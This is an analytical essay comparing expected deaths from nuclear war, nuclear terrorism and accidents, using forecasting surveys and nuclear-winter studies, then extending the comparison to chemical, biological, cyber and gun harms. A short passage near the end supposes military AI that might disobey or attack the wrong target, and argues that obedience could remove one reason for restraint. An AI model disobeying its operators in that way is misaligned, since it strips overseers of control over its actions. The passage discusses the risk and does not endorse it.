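Sceptics such as Mueller think setting off a nuclear weapon was always beyond terrorists. The National Defense University's *Nuclear terrorism imminent threat* gives two reasons to doubt that an attack is inevitable: the operation is very difficult, and governments can disrupt the plotters. It also notes that specialists have never agreed on why no attack has happened.

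Allison replies that a warning can lead people to prevent the event it describes. When the Soviet Union was collapsing in December 1991, Dick Cheney, the US defense secretary, said that as many as 250 Soviet nuclear weapons could go missing even if the country kept control of 99% of them. The United States then paid for a programme to help move the weapons to Russia or dismantle them, and 25 years later nobody had found any that had gone missing. The number of states with weapons-usable material fell from 52 in 1991 to 24 in 2016. More than 50 civilian research reactors shut down or switched to uranium that cannot fuel a bomb. Ukraine had sent away enough material for 15 bombs by 2012, two years before fighting broke out there.

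He illustrates what such work can achieve with an argument he credits to the investor Warren Buffett. If the chance of an attack is 10% a year, the chance of at least one attack in 50 years is 99.5%. Cutting the yearly chance to 1% reduces the 50-year figure to 39.5%, so an attack that is nearly inevitable on the present course may still be preventable.

Allison, however, did not lower his own forecast. He concluded in 2018 that other changes had cancelled out the progress, including North Korea's growing arsenal, Pakistan's small battlefield weapons and the end of most American-Russian cooperation on nuclear security after 2014. He may be right, but a forecast that stays at 51% through both good and bad news is difficult to test.

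Timing is the simplest of several kinds of evidence that could help separate the two explanations. If guards and locks made the difference, terrorists should have had their best chance in the early 1990s, when security at former Soviet sites was at its worst. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both looked for material in that decade and found none, which favours the sceptics. But the last seizures of kilogram quantities date from the same period, so thieves were able to get dangerous amounts. Much of the American-funded security work came later, and the end of the post-Soviet chaos may explain part of the improvement.

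A better test would compare thefts at sites before and after they improved their security. If Allison is right, thefts should fall at those sites but not at similar ones that made no changes. However, governments keep most of the necessary records secret. The breakdown of cooperation with Russia in 2014 offers a rough test. If he is right, thefts there should eventually rise, although the equipment that the United States paid for stayed in place.

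Captured documents and interrogations could show why plotters gave up. Allison's account would gain support if guards and police got in their way, and Mueller's would if they were swindled or lacked money or technical skill. The little public evidence on Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda fits Mueller's account better, but two groups are a small sample.

The absence of other large attacks also supports the sceptics' view. Allison notes that between 2001 and late 2017 no terrorist attack in the United States killed more than 100 people, although guns, trucks and crowded places were easy to find. Security at uranium stores cannot explain the lack of such attacks. He thinks it was mainly because terrorists lacked organisational skill, and a group that struggles to plan a large conventional attack would struggle even more with a nuclear one.

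The two explanations overlap, because one reason the task is hard is that governments guard the material. Even Allison considers producing fissile material the hardest part of making a bomb. The CIA judged in 2002 that stolen or purchased material would have shortened Iraq's path to a weapon from years to months. If material was the main bottleneck for a state with its own scientists and factories, it would have been a bigger one for a terrorist group. Scarce material is therefore the best-supported reason that non-state groups have not used nuclear weapons. This scarcity has to do with how people make the weapons and is unrelated to whether the weapons obey.

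### Would a state hand over a bomb?

A group could avoid the hardest steps if a friendly government gave it a weapon. The fear that Iraq might do so helped justify the 2003 invasion. Lieber and Press argue in *The Sham of All Fears* that no rational government would take the risk. A leader who did not mind retaliation could attack directly, so using terrorists makes sense only if the sponsor expects to stay anonymous.

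Lieber and Press tested that expectation against a database of more than 18,000 conventional terrorist attacks between 1998 and 2008, according to the Wilson Quarterly's *Who's afraid of nuclear terrorism?* (2013). Investigators identified the culprits in about three-quarters of the attacks that killed 100 people or more, and in 36 of the 37 attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or one of its major allies.

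If a government gave a terrorist group a nuclear weapon, investigators who identified the group after an attack could fairly easily trace it to its sponsor. A government would entrust a nuclear weapon only to a group it had worked with for years. Few established groups have a state sponsor, and most that do have only one. Among the states that sponsored terrorism in 2013, only Pakistan had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. The sponsor would also lose control of the weapon, since the group might choose a different target or reveal where the weapon came from.

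The 97% figure may not apply to nuclear attacks, because it comes from conventional ones, and some groups claim responsibility for their attacks, which a group protecting a nuclear sponsor would not do. A government might also identify a sponsor without punishing it. Allison cites North Korea, which helped Syria build a plutonium-producing reactor. President Bush had warned in 2006 that he would hold North Korea fully accountable for any such transfer, but in October 2008, about 13 months after Israel bombed the reactor, he took North Korea off the American list of states that sponsor terrorism. It is hard to believe, though, that any government would respond as mildly to a nuclear bomb set off in a foreign city.

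A reader of Lieber and Press's article suggested that a regime might give terrorists a bomb and blame rogue officers. Press replied that a leader cautious enough to avoid a direct attack would be unlikely to risk his country in the hope that his enemies would show mercy. He conceded that a rogue commander might get hold of a bomb if a nuclear state collapsed. Lieber and Press's argument covers only deliberate transfers, and deterrence does little to prevent a theft the government knows nothing about.

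### Would a group with a bomb use it?

McIntosh and Storey (2018), in *Between acquisition and use*, challenge the assumption in most forecasts that a terrorist group that obtained a nuclear weapon would set it off. They argue that the group would have more attractive options than an immediate attack, that its internal politics would make detonation unlikely, and that an attack would increase the threats to its survival.

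A group might use a bomb as states usually do, to bargain or to deter. The Nautilus Institute's *The Non-State Dimension of Nuclear Command, Control and Communications* imagines an American president who must decide whether to kill the leaders of a group that has obtained nuclear weapons. The leaders may want only to negotiate. They may also have told their followers to detonate the weapons if they die, so killing them could cause the attack the president meant to prevent.

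The published reply, *Defending the "Acquisition-use presumption" in assessing the likelihood of nuclear terrorism* (2019), rejects all three arguments and maintains that forecasters can still reasonably assume that a group with a nuclear weapon would use it. There is a good case for that view. The groups most willing to spend years and a fortune on a nuclear weapon are probably those most determined to kill on that scale. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, had sarin and used it. A terrorist group also has no secure second strike, and its enemies would search intensively for the weapon once they learned of it, so the group would be under strong pressure to use it before losing it.

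McIntosh and Storey's argument is stronger for groups that govern territory or hope to, because they have something to lose and could gain from a threat. Brian Jenkins, a leading American specialist on terrorism, wrote in 1975 that terrorists wanted "a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead". By 2006 he thought that many wanted both. No group has had to choose whether to set off a nuclear weapon, so neither side can point to a case. Even if McIntosh and Storey are right about most groups, a forecaster would need to be confident about the particular group that got a bomb.

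## How do war, accident and terrorism compare in expected deaths?

On plausible figures, nuclear war accounts for a few hundred times as many expected deaths a year as nuclear terrorism, and over a thousand times as many as accidental detonation. The probabilities used here are little better than guesses. Estimates of how many people each event would kill are somewhat firmer, and they differ so much from one event to another that the ranking would hold even if the probabilities were far off.

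### What do 81 quiet years prove?

Since August 1945, no state has attacked another with a nuclear weapon and no terrorist has set one off. Statisticians have a shortcut for such cases, called the rule of three. If an event has not happened in *n* years, its yearly chance is probably below 3/*n*, which is 3.7% for 81 years.

1. If the yearly chance is *p*, the chance of 81 years in a row without the event is (1 − *p*)<sup>81</sup>.
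2. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would have given such a long quiet run less than a 5% chance.
3. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>81</sup> = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3.6%. The shortcut comes out slightly higher. It uses the number 3 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

War and terrorism have the same ceiling on their yearly risk because neither has happened, so the record alone can't rank them. It would fit a risk of 1 in 50 a year for war and 1 in a million for terrorism, or the other way round. The ceiling for terrorism rises to about 8% if we count only the years since around 1990, when the first groups known to have looked for a bomb began.

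The ceiling also applies only to the average year. October 1962 was far more dangerous than most months since, and the next crisis could be dangerous too, even if the average is low.

Survivorship bias is another objection to treating the years without nuclear war as evidence of safety. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be left to examine the record, so anyone who can examine it will find no such war, however dangerous the period was. This is a serious problem for estimating the risk of extinction, but much less of one for smaller wars. Even under the highest published estimate of deaths from a nuclear war, around two billion people would survive. The objection doesn't apply at all to a terrorist bomb in one city. The record is therefore, at most, slightly weaker evidence of safety from war than of safety from terrorism.

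### What do forecasters expect?

Ranking the two probabilities therefore takes judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest survey of expert judgements on nuclear risk, reported in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024). The respondents were 110 specialists in nuclear policy and 41 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. The main question was how likely it is that, by 2045, nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period.

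The median expert answered 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, or about 0.25% and 0.05% a year. The median among 401 members of the public was 10%. The middle half of answers ranged from 1% to 18.5% among experts and from 0.15% to 2.3% among superforecasters. People with high forecasts cited conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of weapons and the decline of arms control. Those with low forecasts cited the long period without nuclear use, and some doubted that a war would hit enough large cities to kill 10 million people.

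Participants also estimated the chance of particular events before 2030 and how much each event would change their forecast of a catastrophe. Together, these answers roughly measure how much each channel contributes to the total. For example, the median expert gave a 1% chance to a deliberate nuclear detonation other than a test, and would raise the forecast from 5% to 20% if one happened. Such a detonation therefore contributes 1% of that 15-point rise, or 0.15 percentage points. The forecast would fall by about that much if the expert learned that no such detonation would happen.

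| Event before 2030 | Experts: chance | Experts: risk multiplied by | Experts: contribution (points) | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: risk multiplied by | Superforecasters: contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate detonation | 1.0% | 4 | 0.15 | 0.5% | 6.7 | 0.03 |
| Inadvertent detonation, after a false belief of being under attack | 1.3% | 3 | 0.13 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.002 |
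| Accidental detonation | 1.0% | 1 | 0 | 0.05% | 1 | 0 |
| A non-state group acquires a nuclear weapon | 1.0% | 2 | 0.05 | 0.3% | 1.8 | 0.002 |

By this measure, experts and superforecasters both ranked deliberate use by states first. They disagreed most about mistakes. The superforecasters' probability of an accidental detonation was a twentieth of the experts', and their probability of a launch on a false alarm was about a thirteenth. The median participant would not change the main forecast after an accidental detonation, although about half of the experts would raise it. Roughly 15% of participants would lower it, because they thought the shock might lead governments to reduce the danger.

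These contributions are crude. Each one multiplies the medians of separate questions, and an expert who gave a typical answer to one question may have given an extreme answer to another. The forecasts are also conditional, so they don't isolate the effect of each event. For example, if a terrorist group obtained a bomb, someone might raise their forecast because a nuclear state had lost control of its arsenal, whatever the group did next.

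A single terrorist bomb would kill far fewer people than the threshold of 10 million. The experts who doubled their forecast must have been thinking mainly of several bombs, a war that followed an attack, or whatever upheaval had let terrorists obtain the weapon. The 0.05 points therefore leave out attacks with a single bomb, the most likely kind of nuclear terrorism, and deaths from those attacks need a separate estimate.

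The experts' contributions add up to only 0.33 of their 5 points, partly because the events had to happen before 2030 while the main forecast ran to 2045. Another part of the survey suggests that false alarms matter more than their 0.13 points imply. Williams and colleagues asked participants what would happen if every nuclear state reviewed its systems for ways they could cause a mistaken or accidental launch, counting only the effects of the reviews themselves. The median expert thought the reviews would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster by 10%. Some of that benefit might come from better decisions about deliberate use. But the reviews would not find or fix every fault, so the share of the risk that comes from mistakes could also be larger than 20%.

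The contrast with terrorism is sharper for conventional wars. The median expert in the survey gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2030 a 25% chance and estimated that it would multiply the risk of catastrophe by 2.3. By the same arithmetic, a possible invasion contributes 1.6 percentage points to the risk, about thirty times as much as a non-state group acquiring a weapon. Fighting between Russia and a NATO country other than the United States contributes about one point. Only 36 experts gave usable answers on Taiwan and 50 on Russia. These contributions also overlap with the figures in the table, because deliberate or inadvertent nuclear use would probably begin with a conventional war.

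### How do other estimates compare?

Earlier surveys used smaller groups and different definitions of nuclear war. Williams and colleagues converted those surveys' results into yearly rates. The table adds the equivalent rates for the 2024 survey.

| Respondents | Event | Median chance | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
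| 79 security experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 50 security experts, 2015 | Nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War | 5% to 6.8% | 0.2% to 0.45% |
| 12 experts, 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 1.8% | 0.06% |
| 110 nuclear experts, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
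| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |

The estimate for 2015 is a range because Williams and colleagues give two different figures for the same poll. Senator Lugar commissioned the 2005 survey. Its median of 20% is well below its average of 29%, presumably because a few respondents gave very high answers. The survey counted attacks of any size, including terrorist ones, which helps to explain why its yearly rate is the highest. Among the expert surveys, the lowest rate is for a war that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

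Estimates made during crises are much higher. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, cites President Kennedy's guess that the Cuban missile crisis had a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war. In late 2022 American intelligence agencies reportedly put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine at 50% if its forces suffered a severe enough defeat. Bunn mentions a Ukrainian threat to Crimea as such a defeat, while the journalist Bob Woodward describes the encirclement of Russian troops at Kherson. Those troops withdrew that November before Ukrainian forces could surround them, so the estimate was never tested.

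High estimates of the chance of war in a single crisis are consistent with low yearly averages. If the period since 1945 had contained one crisis with a one-in-three chance of war and no other danger, the average would be 0.4% a year. Over a century, though, the experts' 0.25% a year adds up to a 22% chance.

These numbers are uncertain partly because it is hard to judge whether a crisis will escalate. Analysts in the 1960s found this so hard that they came to rely on war games, according to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). Forecasters normally improve by comparing their predictions with what happened, but Kwong, Bartoux and Acton point out in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) that nuclear forecasters can't do this, because there have been only a few crises in which nuclear use was remotely plausible.

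Kwong and colleagues cite eight forecasters with excellent records who, in March 2022, estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the next month. The highest estimate, 0.02%, was about four million times the lowest, 0.000000005%. In 2024 the three researchers ran workshops in which 36 specialists and forecasters estimated how far hypothetical crises with Russia, China and North Korea would escalate, and those estimates also varied enormously. The researchers attribute the variation mainly to real disagreement about how wars escalate and secondarily to weaknesses in forecasting. If they are right, asking more people the same questions will not resolve the disagreement.

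Forecasts of nuclear terrorism vary even more, by up to nine orders of magnitude. A ranking that depended on the ratio between the two probabilities would be very unreliable.

### How many people would one bomb kill?

No terrorist nuclear attack has happened, so Hiroshima and Nagasaki are the closest comparison. Each bomb killed somewhere between 40,000 and 140,000 people. A crude terrorist device would probably be no more powerful. It would also explode at street level, where buildings would block some of the heat and blast, but it would produce much more fallout.

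The death toll would depend heavily on the location. In 2006 researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated that a ten-kiloton bomb in a shipping container at the port of Long Beach, California, would kill about 60,000 people. Harvard researchers had earlier estimated that a bomb of that size at Grand Central station in New York would kill about half a million on a working day. For a rough calculation, 100,000 is a reasonable figure, though it could be too low by a factor of five.

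An accidental detonation is harder to assess. Military warheads are usually much more powerful than anything a terrorist group could build, but states keep most of them at bases, in silos or at sea, away from the centres of large cities. An accident could kill anywhere from almost nobody to more than a million people.

### How many people would a war kill?

The most widely cited estimates of deaths from nuclear war come from Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock*. They modelled six wars that would put between 5 million and 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. The smallest, fought with about 100 weapons, would kill 27 million people directly and another 255 million through famine, according to CBS News. The largest, fought with 4,400 weapons between Russia and the United States and its allies,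 would kill 360 million people directly and more than 5 billion through famine. Xia and colleagues also estimate that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people.

The deaths by famine would result from "nuclear winter", a chain of events with four main steps.

1. Nuclear explosions set cities alight, and in some places the separate fires merge into a firestorm.
2. Heat carries the soot upwards. Rain soon washes out any that stays in the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can remain there for years.
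3. The soot spreads around the world and absorbs sunlight. The surface starts to cool within weeks and is coldest two to three years after the war.
4. Harvests fail, even in countries far from the fighting, and people starve unless they can find other food.

Scientists broadly agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about whether a nuclear war would put that much there. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes a split between institutions that goes back to the 1980s. Scientists at universities and civilian laboratories have mostly found that a nuclear war would severely disrupt the climate, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have mostly doubted it.

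Ross thinks the institutions' interests help to explain this. If a successful surprise attack would starve the attacker's own population, a strategy that depends on striking first makes little sense, and the weapons laboratories would lose one of the arguments for their work. Many of the university scientists hope their findings will discourage such strategies. These motives don't show who is right about the physics, and both groups' work is open to criticism. Existential Crunch's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (2026), a review written for a United Nations panel on the effects of nuclear war, notes that outsiders cannot easily get the data and code behind the sceptical research from Los Alamos. It also notes that many of the pessimistic studies rely on the same few climate simulations, and that critics consider their assumptions too gloomy.

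The main unknown is how much of a modern city would burn. Depending on the answer, published estimates range from nuclear winter being impossible to its being certain. Congress requested an independent assessment, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee did no modelling of its own and did not predict a death toll. It proposed that future studies examine wars with 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, as well as a single detonation, and thought states more likely to use about half of their arsenals than all of them. It also explained that uncertainty accumulates from each step to the next and is greatest for the fires and the response of societies.

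The famine figures depend heavily on that response. Xia and colleagues assume that all international food trade stops and that people adapt very little. Other researchers, whose work Existential Crunch reviews, assume that trade continues and that people quickly switch to foods such as seaweed and relocated crops. They find that many of the famine deaths, and possibly all of them, could be prevented. That seems optimistic for the years after a nuclear war, when governments would be tempted to keep their food at home. Until the United Nations panel reports, which is due in 2027, it is safer to base the comparison on deaths from the explosions and treat famine deaths as a possible and very large addition.

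### A worked comparison

The figures below are illustrative. The experts put the yearly chance of war at 0.25%, which is split here between deliberate use and inadvertent war in proportion to their contributions in the survey answers. The toll of 100 million lies between the direct deaths in Xia and colleagues' smallest and largest war scenarios, and leaves out famine. The chance of accidental detonation also comes from the experts. The 1% for terrorism is deliberately high, since the same experts gave a 1% chance that any group would even acquire a weapon over nearly six years.

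| Channel | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| War, deliberate | 0.13% | 100 million | 130,000 |
| War, inadvertent | 0.12% | 100 million | 120,000 |
| **War, total** | **0.25%** | **100 million** | **250,000** |
| Terrorist bomb | 1% | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Accidental detonation | 0.2% | 100,000 | 200 |

In the example, war causes 250 times as many expected deaths as terrorism, even though terrorism is four times as likely. A war that kills 100 million people kills as many as 1,000 terrorist bombs that kill 100,000 each, so terrorism would have to be 1,000 times as likely as war to match its expected deaths. If the chance of war is 0.25% a year, that would mean two or three terrorist nuclear attacks every year. Even Garwin's forecast of 20% a year would give only 20,000 expected deaths a year from terrorism.

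The absence of any nuclear terrorist attack so far limits the chance of one to at most about 3.7% a year. If an attack killed 100,000 people, that would mean at most 3,700 expected deaths a year. A nuclear war that killed 100 million people would rank below that only if its yearly chance were less than 1 in 27,000. Even the superforecasters, who were much less worried than the experts, put the chance of war at about 1 in 2,000 a year.

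War and terrorism have equal expected deaths only if every assumption is chosen to lower the figure for war or raise the figure for terrorism. Suppose the superforecasters are right about the chance of war, and a typical war would kill only 10 million people, the fewest their question allowed. Expected deaths from war are then 5,000 a year. Terrorism would match this if we kept the generous 1% annual chance of an attack and assumed that every attack killed 500,000 people, as in the Grand Central estimate. But the superforecasters put the chance of a non-state group even acquiring a weapon at only about 0.05% a year.

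More seriously, one channel can set off another. A government that lost a city to terrorists might attack the state it blamed, or mistake the explosion for the start of a war. If one terrorist bomb in a hundred led to a war that killed 100 million people, that would add 10,000 expected deaths a year to the example, ten times the number from the bombs themselves. Preventing nuclear terrorism may therefore save many more people than the bombs alone would kill. But nearly all the extra deaths would come from states' weapons, and the total would still be far below 250,000.

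Nuclear winter would widen the gap between war and the other two risks. If one war in ten caused a famine that killed 2 billion people, the average war would kill 300 million instead of 100 million, and expected deaths would rise from 250,000 to 750,000 a year. If nuclear winter is impossible, expected deaths stay at 250,000 a year, so the dispute over it can't change the order of the risks, though it matters greatly for how much governments should spend on preventing war.

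In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* used a similar measure, ranking threats by the expected loss of healthy years of life by 2100 that better policy could prevent. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the commission's list of 17 threats includes both nuclear war and obesity. Obesity qualifies because it harms a vast number of people every year, and nuclear war because it could harm so many at once. The commission left out asteroid strikes, which could also kill billions, because they are too unlikely before 2100. Severity can therefore make up for a low probability only to a point. War ranks above terrorism only if its yearly probability is not vanishingly small, and the near misses of the Cold War are the best reason to think that it isn't.

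A nuclear war would kill more people than a terrorist bomb mainly because it would use more weapons. In the largest war that Xia and colleagues modelled, each weapon would directly kill about 82,000 people on average, slightly fewer than the terrorist bomb in the example. States could kill hundreds of millions because they have thousands of weapons, while a terrorist group would struggle to get one. A group that could build a thousand bombs would be as dangerous as a nuclear state, and perhaps more dangerous because it would be harder to deter.

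## Does the ranking hold for chemical, biological and cyber weapons?

Nuclear weapons are only one technology and only states have had them, so the best test of the ranking is weapons that both states and other groups have used. States have caused nearly all the deaths from chemical and biological weapons, as they have from nuclear ones. The comparison between states and other groups is close for cyberattacks, and in some recent years more people have been murdered with guns than killed in wars.

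### Chemical weapons

Armies used about 125,000 tons of poisonous chemicals in the First World War. The chemicals killed about 90,000 people and injured 1.3 million, according to *Trauma-toxicology*, a medical review. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s. *A case control study of cardiovascular health* estimates that there were more than 100,000 Iranian victims, most of them injured rather than killed, and notes that the official count leaves out civilians in border towns. In 1988 Iraq attacked its own Kurdish citizens in Halabja, where about 5,000 people died immediately, according to *Health perspectives among Halabja’s civilian survivors of sulfur mustard exposure*.

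Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that also looked for uranium, killed about 23 people with chemical weapons. Japan's Ministry of Justice, in *Other Violent Incidents*, attributes eight deaths to a 1994 sarin attack in Matsumoto, 13 to the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, and one to an injection of the nerve agent VX. The Japan Times (2025) puts the subway toll at 14. The cult wanted to kill many more and had nearly finished a sarin factory, but it had no good way to spread the gas. On the subway, its members pierced plastic bags of sarin with the tips of their umbrellas.

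In Syria's civil war, a state and a terrorist group both used chemical weapons. GPPi's *Nowhere to Hide* (2019), a study by a Berlin research institute, counts at least 336 chemical attacks and attributes about 98% of them to the Assad government and the rest, about seven, to the Islamic State. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical, so the government's advantage probably lay mostly in its aircraft and organised army. Even so, GPPi (2020) finds that chemical weapons caused only a tiny minority of the war's deaths.

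### Biological weapons

Japan's army ran the deadliest known biological weapons programme. Its founder, the army doctor Shiro Ishii, argued that germ weapons must be powerful because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned them. His Unit 731 spread plague, cholera and other diseases in China. Grunden and Tuovinen (2025), in *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, put the deaths and casualties at tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands, and estimate that 3,000 prisoners died at the unit's main site. The range is wide partly because the unit burned its documents when Japan surrendered. Early researchers had to rely on memoirs and the records of a Soviet trial, according to *Global research on Unit 731 medical atrocities* (Yang and Wang, 2026).

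The Soviet programme was much larger, with as many as 60,000 staff, but nobody has confirmed that it killed an enemy. It did kill at least 68 Soviet citizens in 1979, when a badly maintained air filter at a military plant in Sverdlovsk let anthrax spores escape.

Non-state groups have killed very few people with germs. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, but he died before he could stand trial. If that is right, even this attack depended on a state's facilities. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, counts only one other known attempt by a non-state group to make germs and spread them through the air, a failed one by Aum Shinrikyo. The Rajneeshee cult contaminated food in Oregon restaurants with salmonella in 1984, which made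 about 750 people ill but killed nobody.

Germs are cheap, and several dangerous ones occur in nature, but turning them into a weapon takes practice. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary who studied Aum Shinrikyo, said growing bacteria requires a "hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

Accident ranks higher for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, since the Sverdlovsk leak killed many more people than all known biological terrorism. It could rank higher still if we include civilian research. Scientists and intelligence agencies have not settled whether the virus that causes COVID-19 came from an animal or from a laboratory in Wuhan. If it came from the laboratory, one accident killed millions of people, far more than all biological attacks in history combined. A nuclear accident could destroy a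 city, but an accident with a contagious germ could harm people much farther away because the germ keeps spreading after its release.

### Cyberattacks and guns

The most expensive cyberattack so far was probably NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence released in Ukraine in June 2017 through an update to tax software. It spread to companies around the world and permanently scrambled the data on infected computers, so their owners had to wipe them and reinstall the software. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

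Criminals more often use ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, has counted more than $4 billion in ransom payments between 2019 and 2024. The disruption costs much more than the ransoms. One attack in 2024, on the American payments company Change Healthcare, cost its owner about $3 billion. Together, criminal attacks have therefore probably done more damage than NotPetya, although no single one has matched it. States use ransomware too. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry, a ransomware attack that disrupted British hospitals in 2017.

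Guns are the easiest of these weapons to get. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime counted 464,000 homicides in 2017, about 240,000 of them with firearms. Armed conflicts worldwide killed about 89,000 people that year, with weapons of every kind, and rebels rather than states caused some of those deaths.

| Weapon | Harm by states | Harm by non-state actors | Main obstacle to getting and using it |
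|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 110,000 to 210,000 deaths in 1945 | None | Fissile material |
| Chemical | About 90,000 deaths in the First World War, 5,000 at Halabja | About 23 deaths (Aum Shinrikyo) | A way to spread the gas |
| Biological | Tens to hundreds of thousands of deaths and casualties in China | 5 deaths (2001 letters) | Laboratory skill |
| Cyber | More than $10 billion (NotPetya) | More than $4 billion in ransoms, and larger losses from disruption | Technical skill, which criminals can hire |
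| Guns | Fewer than 89,000 deaths in 2017 | About 240,000 homicides in 2017 | Price and local law |

### Does easier access raise the non-state share?

The non-state share of the harm is zero for nuclear weapons, far below 1% for chemical and biological ones, perhaps half or more for cyberattacks, and well over half for guns in a year like 2017. The share seems to rise as weapons become easier to get, provided that "easier" covers both the skill needed to use them and the price of the ingredients.

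Five weapons are a small sample. If ease of access had nothing to do with the non-state share, the two rankings would still match this closely about once in 60 tries, counting chemical and biological weapons as tied. That figure makes the pattern look stronger than it is, because anyone who ranks the weapons by ease of access already knows who has used them. The measures also differ, since the harm from cyberattacks is mostly financial.

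Profit is another possible explanation. Criminals can make money with ransomware and guns, but hardly anyone can make money by releasing anthrax. The two weapons with the largest non-state shares are the easiest to get and also the most useful for ordinary crime, so the figures can't show whether ease of access or profit matters more.

The ranking also depends on the period measured. Criminals can kill more people than states in a typical year but fewer over a century, because a few enormous wars account for so many of the deaths. The Second World War killed more than 60 million people with all kinds of weapons, about as many as 130 years of homicides at the 2017 rate. No cyberwar has reached that scale, so NotPetya may be a poor guide to what states could do.

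The comparison also doesn't show a trend. The economist Robin Hanson wrote in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he had yet to see data showing small groups doing more harm over time with guns, germs, hacking or anything else. A difference between guns and nuclear weapons isn't evidence of such an increase, since both have existed for decades. The evidence suggests that states dominate when a weapon is scarce or hard to use, but that their lead is much less secure when it is plentiful and easy to use.

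### Do armed forces want weapons they can control?

Armed forces want to harm the enemy without harming their own side, and biological weapons do this poorly. British and American trials at sea in the late 1940s and early 1950s found that germs died quickly in the open air, sometimes within seconds in sunlight. A disease may also take days or weeks to disable anyone, and a contagious one can spread back to the attacker. *Plagued by the Past, Pressed by the Present* describes how American and Soviet scientists tried to replace Japan's unpredictable plague-infected fleas with germs they could spray. Only the Soviet Union produced such a weapon in quantity.

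When President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, one of the official reasons was that they were "unpredictable", according to *Biological warfare*, a book review in *Issues in Science and Technology*. But the programme had just reached fruition after 25 years of work, so unpredictability was probably not the whole explanation. The United States also had nuclear weapons and could do without biological ones. Grunden and Tuovinen think fear of retaliation in kind restrained states more than the law did. Most of the states that used chemical or biological weapons attacked enemies who could not retaliate in kind.

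A calculation shows why better control should increase demand for a weapon. Suppose a weapon gains its owner 10 points when it works as intended and loses 30 when it goes wrong. If it works 70% of the time, using it loses 2 points on average (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30). If it works 99% of the time, using it gains 9.6 on average. A commander who would have left the less reliable weapon in storage now has a reason to use it, even though it is no more powerful.

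The same reasoning applies to AI. A general who suspects that an AI might disobey, or attack the wrong target, has a reason to keep it away from weapons. Making AI obedient would remove that reason, so it could increase the danger of war even as it reduced the danger of accidents. It might also increase the share of the danger that comes from states, because some terrorists care less about control than armies do. Bleek finds, for example, that repeated failures did not discourage Aum Shinrikyo from working on biological weapons.

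There are several reasons to doubt that the effect would be large.

- **States also acquire weapons they control badly.** The Soviet Union expanded its biological programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. NotPetya spread back into Russia and infected computers at Rosneft, the state oil company.
- **Armed forces already use AI that is not reliably obedient.** The Pentagon uses it for planning and intelligence analysis. If fear of falling behind is enough to make them adopt it, better control may add little to demand.
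- **More use need not mean more deaths.** A weapon that reliably hits only its target could kill fewer civilians than the artillery it replaced, although it might also make leaders readier to start a war.

The most defensible version of the argument is that obedience removes one reason for restraint. The difficulty of controlling biological weapons was at most part of the reason the United States gave them up, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from making them.

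### What if anyone could make a nuclear weapon?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a thought experiment called "easy nukes" in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He supposes that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard, who first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, had found a way to make a bomb without fissile material, from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

1. Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but he could not persuade other physicists to stop publishing without explaining why, and that would spread the secret.
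2. The US government might ban research in nuclear physics. Dismissed physicists would wonder about the reason, some would work it out, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery.
3. Once people had begun to destroy cities, governments could try to ban the materials. Metal is too useful to ban, though, and pieces of glass would remain everywhere.
4. In the better outcome, people would abandon the cities and live under constant surveillance. In the worse one, societies would break into factions and fight nuclear civil wars until nobody could put a bomb together.

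Bostrom's argument depends on what he calls the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would cause destruction on this scale even at great cost to themselves. If one person in ten million would set off a bomb, there would be 800 such people among the world's eight billion. If each set off one bomb that killed 100,000 people, 80 million would die. The experts' estimates of nuclear war implied about 250,000 expected deaths a year, and non-state actors would exceed that with three such bombs a year.

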